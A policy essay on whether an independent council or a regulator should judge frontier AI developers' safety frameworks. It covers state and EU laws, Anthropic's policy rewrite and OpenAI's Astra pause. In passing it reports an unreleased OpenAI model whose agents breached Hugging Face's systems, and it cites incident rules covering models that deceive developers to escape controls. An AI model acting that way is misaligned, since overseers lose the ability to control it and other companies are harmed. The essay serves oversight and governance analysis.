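# Independent review of AI developers' safety commitments before a regulator decides

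## What developers promise, who decides, and where a review would fit

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a document stating which severe risks the company tests for, the thresholds at which it will act, and what it will do then. A safety commitment is a single promise made in such a document or in a public pledge.

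Developers first wrote safety frameworks as voluntary policies. Legislators have since based laws on them, and a regulator needs to know whether a framework's promises are adequate before acting on it. The regulator could decide that alone or consult an independent technical body first. People who agree that the promises need checking disagree about whether such a body should exist, who should run it, and how much its opinion should count.

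### What a safety framework contains

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the frameworks of twelve companies and describe four parts that a complete one should have. First, the developer explains how it looks for risks, both familiar ones (help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over the system) and those nobody has listed yet. Second, it sets a limit on the risk it will accept and chooses a measurable proxy for that limit, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. Third, it lists safeguards, including security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), filters on use, and monitoring. Fourth, it names the people who decide and the people who check them. An if-then rule connects these parts. If a test result reaches a certain level, a safeguard must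 meet a certain standard, and a developer that can't meet it stops development or release until it can.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deploying it. A model is "Critical" if it could open up entirely new routes to harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards during its development too. In cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

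OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026. Its model Astra performed well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out Critical capability, so it paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said the same month that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023.

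OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the response and then began revising the document. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) names two groups that may review such decisions, its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, both of which are part of OpenAI's own structure. The company said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's cyber capabilities before release. Those tests would be useful for measuring what the model can do, but they would not establish whether the promised response is strong enough.

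A lot hangs on the word "sufficiently" in OpenAI's promise, and other companies write the same way. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" around decisions as large as pausing development, thresholds that rest on words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached, and promises to develop safeguards at some later point instead of naming them now. They conclude that current frameworks work better as tools for a company's own risk management than as something outsiders can hold it to. (They graded documents, so a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score.)

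### Compliance and adequacy, feasibility and ambition

An outsider can check a developer's framework in two ways. A compliance review checks whether the developer follows its own framework. An adequacy review checks whether following the framework would reduce risk enough.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* and cover only compliance. Their reviewer can turn the framework into a list of controls and check whether each one exists, using organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews and, in the fullest version, the company's code and monitoring systems. In the simplest version they propose, a large accounting firm does the whole review. An accountant can establish that a company ran the test it promised to run, on the date it promised, and sent the result to the person it named. Judging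 whether it was the right test requires someone who knows how models fail, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable isn't a purely technical question.

So a developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance review every year. And a developer that violates a detail of a demanding framework can still pose less risk than a competitor that fully complies with a lax one.

An adequacy review has to weigh two conflicting properties of a commitment, feasibility and ambition. Feasibility is whether the developer can carry out the commitment with the methods, staff and time it has. Ambition is how much risk the commitment would remove, measured against a stated standard.

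Suppose a developer's next model may be good at cyberattacks. The developer could promise to run its existing hacking tests before release and publish the score. Its staff know how to do this, but the promise removes almost no risk because it doesn't require the developer to act on the score. The developer could instead promise to release the model only after proving that no user can ever get around the safeguards. Keeping that promise would remove most of the danger of misuse, but nobody has a method for producing such a proof. The developer would have to shelve the model for good or, more likely, reinterpret "proving" as "testing for a few weeks". A useful commitment falls between these two. Outside specialists attack the safeguards for a fixed period, the framework states beforehand what counts as a failure, and a failure blocks release.

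Real frameworks have this problem with loss of control, where a system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can't stop it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly describe open research directions there instead of safeguards. A reviewer who demands firm commitments could get promises that no one knows how to keep, while one who asks only for what companies can already do would certify current practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), tries to avoid both outcomes. Its minimum standard would take into account what has been proven feasible without being limited to it, so a developer that demonstrates a stronger measure can raise the minimum for everyone in the next cycle.

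The definition of ambition also requires a stated standard, and a framework that promises to reduce risk "sufficiently" doesn't provide one. If the law doesn't provide one either, the reviewer has to invent it.

### What regulators can decide now

Three American states and the European Union have laws that refer to safety frameworks. None of these laws requires someone outside the company to judge the framework adequate before a model is released.

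| Law | Start | Body that receives filings | Largest fine | Outside judgement of adequacy before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Registration 1 January 2027, audits 1 January 2028 | Emergency management agency, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, but a yearly audit of compliance |
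| EU AI Act | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Allowed, not required |

California came first with SB 53. Its central provision, available in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds. It requires the developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model, but leaves the developer to judge whether they are adequate. A developer may also change its framework without permission, as long as it publishes the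 new version and a justification within 30 days.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies check the claims, and lawmakers gather the knowledge they would need for firmer rules. They also say that California must still strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, included outside audits, but these were dropped from SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, expects them to return under a later governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

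New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The version that PYMNTS described prohibited a developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have to judge what was unreasonable, and a court would then decide if the state brought a case. The final text drops this prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and its framework duties are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

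New York adds an office with some powers of its own. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The law lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons as the statement's contents, and nothing about risk, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. The office can also make rules, and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, including that developers send it their frameworks. An adequacy review could grow out of this power, though the wording covers gathering and publishing information and does not clearly let the office reject a framework it finds weak.

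Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois is the only one of the three states with a mandatory outside audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and forbids the developer from tying payment to the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and its report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. This is a serious compliance review, but it does not require the auditor to ask whether the developer set its thresholds too high.

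All three laws fine developers for breaking frameworks they wrote themselves, so the easiest way to avoid a fine is to promise less or to promise vaguely. In California, Stelling and colleagues note, what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. An adequacy review would encourage stronger and more specific promises, which is probably the best argument for having one wherever noncompliance already carries penalties.

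The EU's AI Act gives a public authority more power to judge developers' promises. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria, so officials have a stated standard to apply. The European Commission has also had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request that a provider add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that does not comply with such a request. A formal warning from the Act's scientific panel, called a qualified alert, can prompt an evaluation. A European official can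 therefore find that a developer kept every promise but that the promises were too weak. However, officials do not have to reach a view before release, and a developer can put a model on the market without the AI Office's approval.

US federal law could still replace the state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill would bring the three states' frontier laws under federal control and require developers to undergo review by independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers against set safety outcomes. Its sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear what shape their AI effort would take.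 The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress sits in January.

ARI also claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing" releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, federal officials already make something like adequacy judgements, without a published standard to check them against.

### When a review could come

Homewood and colleagues distinguish reviews done on request, on a schedule and in response to an event, and they suggest one every 12 months for anything beyond the simplest version. A year is a long time in this field, since OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 framework after sixteen months, under pressure from its own test results. Events are therefore the more natural trigger, and there are five candidate events.

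When a developer files or changes a framework, a reviewer can assess the promise by itself, with no finished model or launch date to consider. Thresholds are easiest to debate before anyone knows which product they will delay. California's 30-day rule makes this early review harder because it lets developers publish a change after making it. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened commitments without clear justification. SB 53 now requires developers to give a reason for a change, but the change can stand even if nobody finds the reason convincing.

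Before a large training run, the reviewer can examine only a plan, a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and a description of the security around the computers, because there is no model to test yet. Some promises already apply at this stage, including OpenAI's Critical threshold, and in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). None of the three state laws requires a risk report at the start of training.

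Internal use begins when the company's staff give the model real work and access to real systems. Laws that cover only release miss this step, which has become hard to treat as harmless since an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI now requires its own safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external use. The state laws call for a summary of risks from internal use every three months by default, but a model can do a lot of work between summaries.

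Just before release, the reviewer has a full set of evidence for the first time, including test results to read and safeguards to try to break. But commercial pressure is also highest then, and time is short. The state laws let the developer publish its risk summaries on the day it deploys the model, so an outsider who relies on them may not see them until the model is already in use. A review before release therefore needs a waiting period set by law or an agreement that gives the reviewer early access.

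After an incident, a reviewer would need to establish whether the developer kept its commitments and whether keeping them would have prevented the harm. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The narrow definition covers death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident); and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Under that definition, if a model broke into another company's systems but hurt nobody, the state might receive no report that could start a review. ARI would let both incident reports and whistleblowers trigger what it calls a for-cause examination.

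### Four answers to the question of who should judge

The first answer is a review council, a standing public body of independent experts that publishes an opinion on a framework before the regulator decides but does not itself regulate. ARI holds the second, that the regulator alone should judge whether a framework is adequate and never delegate that judgment, because deciding how much safety is enough is a matter of public policy. The third would leave the judgment to government-licensed private reviewers, to industry bodies, or to insurers who stand to lose money when a developer's promises fail. The fourth would give the review to a regional or international body, because a model examined in one country is soon used in all the others.

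## The case for an independent public council that gives its opinion first

A company that makes a safety commitment can usually also change it, and is most tempted to do so when keeping it would hurt its business most. The regulator that might object gets much of its information from the same company and answers to politicians who may want the industry to grow quickly. The argument for a review council is that giving its opinion before the regulator decides would make both the company and the regulator explain themselves in public.

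### Why companies weaken their promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each listing the safeguards that models of a certain capability would need. If a model reached a capability before Anthropic had the matching safeguards, the company would pause. Anthropic put the third level into effect in May 2025 and left the later ones largely undefined.

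On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise to pause. The company kept all its existing safeguards but moved some stronger ones for future models, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not follow. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

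Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models exist by the time such trials end. Second, politics had turned against regulation, so evidence from one company was unlikely to make governments act on the others. Third, one company might be unable to build the later safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls its highest security standard, Level 5, "currently not possible".

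Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later levels so that compliance was easy, but it said this would undermine the policy's intent. Williams and Freund first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. The company also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

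Some of these are reasons to think the original promise was badly designed and should change. Others are reasons to think it was a good promise that had become too burdensome to keep alone, and a promise like that may be the kind that protects the public.

A developer has a business reason to keep a promise only while the loss from being seen to drop it (L) is larger than the commercial gain from dropping it (G). When the promise concerns a model that nobody has built yet, G is close to zero, so the developer gives up little by making it. G rises as the model gets closer to release, and rises again if a competitor is about to release something similar, but L doesn't automatically rise with it. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic over the rewrite. But the company reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according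 to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so investors don't seem to have minded much.

A council could raise L, because a developer would have to weaken its promise in front of experts who had read the evidence. It would do little to lower G, which falls only when a rule also binds competitors, so that customers can't switch to a company that skipped the safeguard. A council's opinion therefore can't solve the competition problem unless a regulator acts on it and treats all developers alike.

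Competition doesn't always stop a developer from pausing, and Anthropic is also the best example of this. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News reported that the company also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

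A company with that freedom also decides how long the pause lasts and what would end it. Six weeks may be right or far too short, and nobody outside the company has to agree before training starts. Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, and limits on the pace of development.

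Anthropic's policy provides for some outside review. Every year, a third party reviews whether the company has complied with the policy's main procedures. The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the risks of its models and why it decided to proceed. An independent reviewer must examine that report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund call the capability condition a very high bar, since the model would have to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of the policy widened the provision for outside review in April 2026 by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees within the company's governance structure, request a review and approve the choice of reviewer.

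None of these reviewers had to judge whether dropping the promise was justified. A compliance auditor in March 2026 would have checked the company only against the new text.

### Why the regulator may not object

A regulator could ask the question instead, but it would have to know enough to challenge the answer. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) warns that many existing British regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI, and that developers know far more than governments do. At the time, the British government had set aside £10 million to build up its regulators' capabilities, compared with £400 million until the end of the decade for its AI Safety Institute. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models but does not regulate. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year,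 roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Even the developer may not understand what it has seen. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reviews the events that led to the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit about two months later, in July, even though the company had full access to its own systems. A regulator that waits for the company to report a problem will learn of it even later.

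This argument supports having better-informed outsiders, but it doesn't yet support a council, which would depend on the same developers for documents and access. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that any supervisor has this dependence, and they do not think rules can remove it completely. A council would need a legal right to the documents and enough specialists to read them, but a regulator with both would know just as much.

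The Blair Institute would separate the two roles because companies may cooperate more readily with a technical body that can't punish them. It says that becoming a regulator would put AISI's status as a trusted body at risk. This argument is plausible for a body that mainly does research, but it gets weaker the more a council's opinion influences the regulator. If that opinion might lead the regulator to block a model, company lawyers would soon treat the council's questions like the regulator's.

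Political pressure is a stronger reason for separation. A regulator can have the knowledge and powers to act and still hesitate, as Rosenbacke and colleagues show with Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in 2023. The Swiss financial supervisor had expressed concerns about the bank for years and used many of its broad powers, but never its strongest one. With AI, governments may also rely on the companies for their own operations, investment and tax revenue. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a British government struggling to agree how far the rules should go. In the United States, President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An official who reports to a politician with that view takes a personal risk by finding a large company's framework inadequate.

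A council with fixed terms and its own budget could publish that finding first. The official could then cite it instead of starting the argument alone, and a lenient official would have to explain why the experts were wrong. This probably helps most where a government is undecided. A government that openly rejects guardrails can also reject the council's opinion and lose little by it.

### What an opinion issued first would add

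Sweden has used this order for legislation since 1909. Before parliament votes on a law, a council of senior judges called Lagrådet gives its opinion on whether the draft is sound. The council cannot stop the law, but its opinion is published with the bill, as Rosenbacke and colleagues explain, so a government that goes ahead despite objections does so publicly.

The order matters for two reasons. If the council speaks after the regulator, it is criticising a finished decision that the regulator will naturally defend, and the model may already be on sale. Speaking first also makes the council commit itself before it knows what the regulator would like to hear. If the law also includes a comply or explain rule, the regulator must follow each point of the council's advice or publish its reasons for departing from it.

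Lagrådet is still an imperfect model because its judges compare draft laws with a constitution and existing laws, while a council on AI would often have to compare a framework with an unsettled standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues say their historical examples are illustrations and do not show that an arrangement from another field would work for AI.

Anthropic's rewrite illustrates what a council might have contributed. Anthropic cited RAND's statement about Level 5 to support its claim that some safeguards are beyond a single company. But Williams and Freund describe Level 4 as the standard moving into the industry recommendations. A council would have asked whether Level 4 was also impossible for one company or only very expensive. If it was impossible, the council's opinion could have given Anthropic independent support for dropping the promise. If it was only expensive, the regulator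 would have known it faced a competition problem, which it could address by requiring the same security from every company.

A council could also have raised the feasibility problem much earlier. In 2023, Anthropic left its later safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more. An outside reviewer might have pointed out that nobody could tell whether the company could keep a promise to meet an undefined standard. The company might then have made a smaller promise that it could keep.

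Britain came close to a public opinion of this kind on 30 November 2026. AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the same day and set out principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.

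So a technical body's published view can shape what a head of government says. But the letter became public because the Prime Minister asked for it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A prime minister who disliked its contents might not have asked. A review council would have to publish its opinion whether or not the prime minister asked. The letter was also about the technology in general, so no company had to defend its framework.

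### Three proposals that come close

The think tank Policy Exchange made the proposal that borrows most directly from budget policy. In its June 2025 report, *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, de Minckwitz (2025), a former Downing Street adviser, argues that British institutions are too slow for AI. The report calls for an Office for Superintelligence that would work like the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal council (an independent public body that assesses a government's budget forecasts and plans). The new office would give expert guidance to public bodies and audit how well prepared the government is, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*.

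The office would therefore examine the government and not the developers. That is actually a faithful copy of a fiscal council, which also examines the government. A review council would apply the method to private companies, and the change is bigger than it looks. A finance ministry has to produce a budget every year and can't move it to another country. A developer can delay a filing, claim that a document is a trade secret, or release a model somewhere else first. (The same report proposes a "superintelligence council", but this would consist of ministers and isn't a review council either.)

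The Blair Institute's September 2024 paper is closer in subject matter. It proposes that Parliament make AISI an independent technical body by law, with operational freedom and limited political control. One of AISI's tasks would be to support outside assessments of "the adequacy of AI developers' safety practices", which is very close to an adequacy review. AISI could assess frameworks itself when this advanced scientific understanding, but its main job would be to develop the standards that others need for such assessments. The paper does not propose requiring AISI to publish an opinion on every framework, or requiring a regulator to wait for one.

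The paper's example of this division of labour is the National Data Guardian, a British office that issues guidance on health data while a separate regulator holds the enforcement powers. An earlier advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, never got the independence that the government had planned for it, and the paper says this made it less effective. AISI is not yet independent either. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), writing as its directors, still described it as a research organisation within a government department.

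Rosenbacke and colleagues give the most institutional detail, in a draft term sheet from October 2026. Their body would have five to seven named members, including one each from AI safety research, a field such as public health, institutional investment, law or supervision, and a sector that uses AI. No developer or fund being judged could hold a seat. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one.

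Participating developers and large investors would fund the council through a levy paid into a common pool. No contributor could provide more than 20 percent of the money, so the council would need at least five contributors. They would have to commit two years of funding before the council published its first judgement, so that they could not immediately cut off its income over a judgement they disliked.

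The body would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers and update them every six months. The organisation being judged would see the text first, and the body would publish its reply alongside, unchanged. If no developer or fund had taken part after two years, the body would dissolve and say so. This is an honest rule for a voluntary project, but it would let developers and investors end the body by all refusing to take part. A council established by law wouldn't have this weakness, though a later government could abolish it.

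The larger difference is that the body would judge developers' answers to three questions: who inside the company can stop a model, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer needs a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested (or an admission that it has done neither). The body would not evaluate models or certify their safety. A developer could give an excellent answer about who can stop a model and still set the threshold for stopping so high that this person never has a reason to act.

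Three of the four writers disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends, which is a reason for care with their claim that such reviews are practical. It gives less reason to doubt the term sheet, because its rules on money and removal can be judged on their merits.

None of these three proposals would have a public council judge developers' safety commitments before a regulator acts on them. Policy Exchange uses the fiscal model but applies it to a different target. The Blair Institute covers the right subject but would not make an opinion compulsory. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the right procedure, but for a narrower question.

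### An illustration, from filing to decision

The procedure below is invented for illustration and combines parts of these proposals. It takes the eight-week limit and the right of reply from Rosenbacke and colleagues and adds a comply-or-explain rule. It assumes that a law gives the council access to unredacted documents and that a developer may not weaken a commitment before the regulator decides.

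| Day | Who acts | Document | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | New or revised framework, with every change marked | Give the reasons for each change, and the method, staff and date for each commitment |
| 5 | Council | Notice of acceptance | List missing evidence and decide whether the change is minor or needs a full review |
| 6 to 35 | Council and developer | Written questions and answers, test results | The council interviews staff and may ask a technical institute to repeat a test |
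| 42 | Council | Draft opinion, sent to the developer | Judge feasibility and ambition separately, and state the standard used for each |
| 49 | Developer | Reply | Correct errors and mark genuine secrets |
| 56 | Council | Published opinion, with the reply and any dissent | Give reasons, and say how uncertain the council is |
| 84 | Regulator | Published decision | Accept, reject or require changes, and answer each point on which it departs from the opinion |
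| Due date | Developer, then council | Evidence of completion | The council reports whether the developer kept the commitment |

One of Anthropic's goals is an example of how the council would use these documents. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company promised in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The method had to work against the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by the target date of 1 January 2027.

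To assess feasibility, the council would have had a target date, a measurable comparison, a stated confidence level and a technical plan that it could ask to see. It would probably have judged, correctly, that the goal was achievable. Anthropic reported that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties it had run between April and September.

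The opinion on ambition would have been more critical. Anthropic wrote that it may in future face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods, including the bug bounty, can simulate. Matching the bounty would be progress towards handling such attackers, but it wouldn't show that the filters could withstand them. Anthropic also didn't state in the goal what it would do if the new method found holes it could not close, and it judged its own success. The council might have recommended that an outsider make the comparison, and that a certain number of serious unresolved jailbreaks should block a release. On day 84 the regulator could have required the outside comparison and declined to set a number, as long as it explained why. The regulator would still decide how much risk the public should accept.

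Speed would be the main difficulty. If Anthropic had filed version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, the council would have published its opinion on 21 April and the regulator would have decided on 19 May. By then the company had issued versions 3.1 and 3.2, and version 3.3 followed a week later. A council that fully reviewed every revision would always be behind, so in the table it separates out minor changes on day 5.

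The developer shouldn't decide by itself which changes to its policy are minor. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 of its policy as clarifications that did not significantly alter it. One of them concerned the threshold for automated AI research, which could have been read to mean either that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that it had doubled the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic said it had always meant the rate of progress. But researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the rate of progress, for example if they are short of computing power, so a model might reach the threshold much later under the clarified wording. A council might well accept Anthropic's explanation, but it should see the change before deciding whether it's minor.

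The workload looks manageable if the council strictly separates major changes from minor ones. Williams and Freund count twelve companies with frameworks of this kind. One full eight-week review a year for each comes to 96 weeks, so the council would have about two reviews under way at any time. Each further round of major revisions by all twelve would add nearly two more. The council would also need a separate, faster route for a model that crosses a threshold while its review is still open.

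## The case for leaving the judgement to the regulator

With a review council, the regulator would still make the final decision about a developer's framework. Some people would also leave the judgement behind that decision to the regulator, which would hire its own experts.

### Why acceptable risk is a public question

Suppose tests suggest that a new model would add one in a thousand to the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack, but would also speed up medical research. Experts can debate whether those estimates are right, but their knowledge of how models fail doesn't give them a special right to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk, because everyone else would live with the result. In a democracy, people make such choices through officials they can question and replace. Those officials need their own experts to assess the developer's evidence, because otherwise they would have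 to rely on the developer's claims.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Prime Minister Burnham similarly said that elected governments must shape AI's future, according to 10 Downing Street. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that experts advising California's Governor Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards.

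TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that even OpenAI prefers democratically accountable standards to a system in which developers largely write their own rules. (TechRadar also notes that a rich company can absorb the cost of compulsory testing more easily than its smaller rivals.) So there is wide agreement that developers shouldn't set the limit. It's much less clear which public body should, and whether it should take public advice first.

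### ARI's blueprint

ARI has worked out the regulator's role in the most detail. Its plan covers only companies that have started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company's framework must address five risks: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, the developer explains how it tests and why those tests are good enough, which results require a response, and when it will tell the federal government. The framework must also state the conditions for stopping. If there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer halts further development or deployment until it is resolved.

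The regulator then sets minimum standards for these frameworks and updates them on a fixed cycle. It draws on developers' commitments and research, government technical analysis, independent studies and its examiners' findings. But it decides alone, and it can set the standards above average industry practice.

These standards can't fall between cycles, but ARI would let technical requirements change as long as the public's margin of safety does not shrink. If the first standard required outside specialists to attack a model's safeguards for four weeks, and a developer later showed that an automated method finds the same flaws in one week, the regulator could accept the shorter test, but it could not accept a test that finds fewer flaws just because four weeks had become inconvenient. This rule would have stopped the kind of retreat Anthropic made in February 2026, unless the company could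 show equal safety by other means.

Under a rule like this, a regulator may start with a low standard because it can never lower it later. If it demands something impossible by mistake, it will have trouble correcting the error. It also has to decide whether two different tests leave the same margin, and under pressure it could accept one that leaves less.

Government staff would examine every covered developer from the start. Some teams would test the models, while a dedicated oversight team would inspect the company's safety practices. ARI models the oversight team on supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, who watch the largest banks continuously. It wants both testing and inspection because tests can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, and inspections can reveal that the developer never ran the test.

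Private verifiers could join later, in three phases:

1. The government conducts all examinations.
2. For each risk, the government and one accredited verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine the developer for each risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Under ARI's plan, a risk area would move to a later phase only once the regulator certifies that enough accredited verifiers exist for it. ARI designed the plan to work even if a market for verifiers never develops. The government would keep doing a share of examinations in every area so that its staff could still repeat a verifier's work. It would also inspect the verifiers, on the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

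ARI allows only compliance reviews to pass to verifiers. It keeps adequacy reviews with the government in all three phases because a finding that a framework is too weak helps determine what the next standards will require, and a private firm that made such findings would in effect be making policy.

The Federal Reserve model gives the regulator much better information, because its staff would be monitoring developers constantly. It does less to make the regulator willing to act, as Credit Suisse showed. ARI's minimum standards help somewhat with this, because a lenient administration couldn't lower them, although it could leave them unchanged for years or examine developers lightly.

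ARI also needs Congress to pass the plan. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators in the new Congress. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he expects to be very hard without weakening the rules.

### What the Commons committee recommends

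The British committee published its report on 18 November 2026, after hearings with developers and former employees. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, from the Society for Computers & Law, gives the fullest account of its recommendations. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

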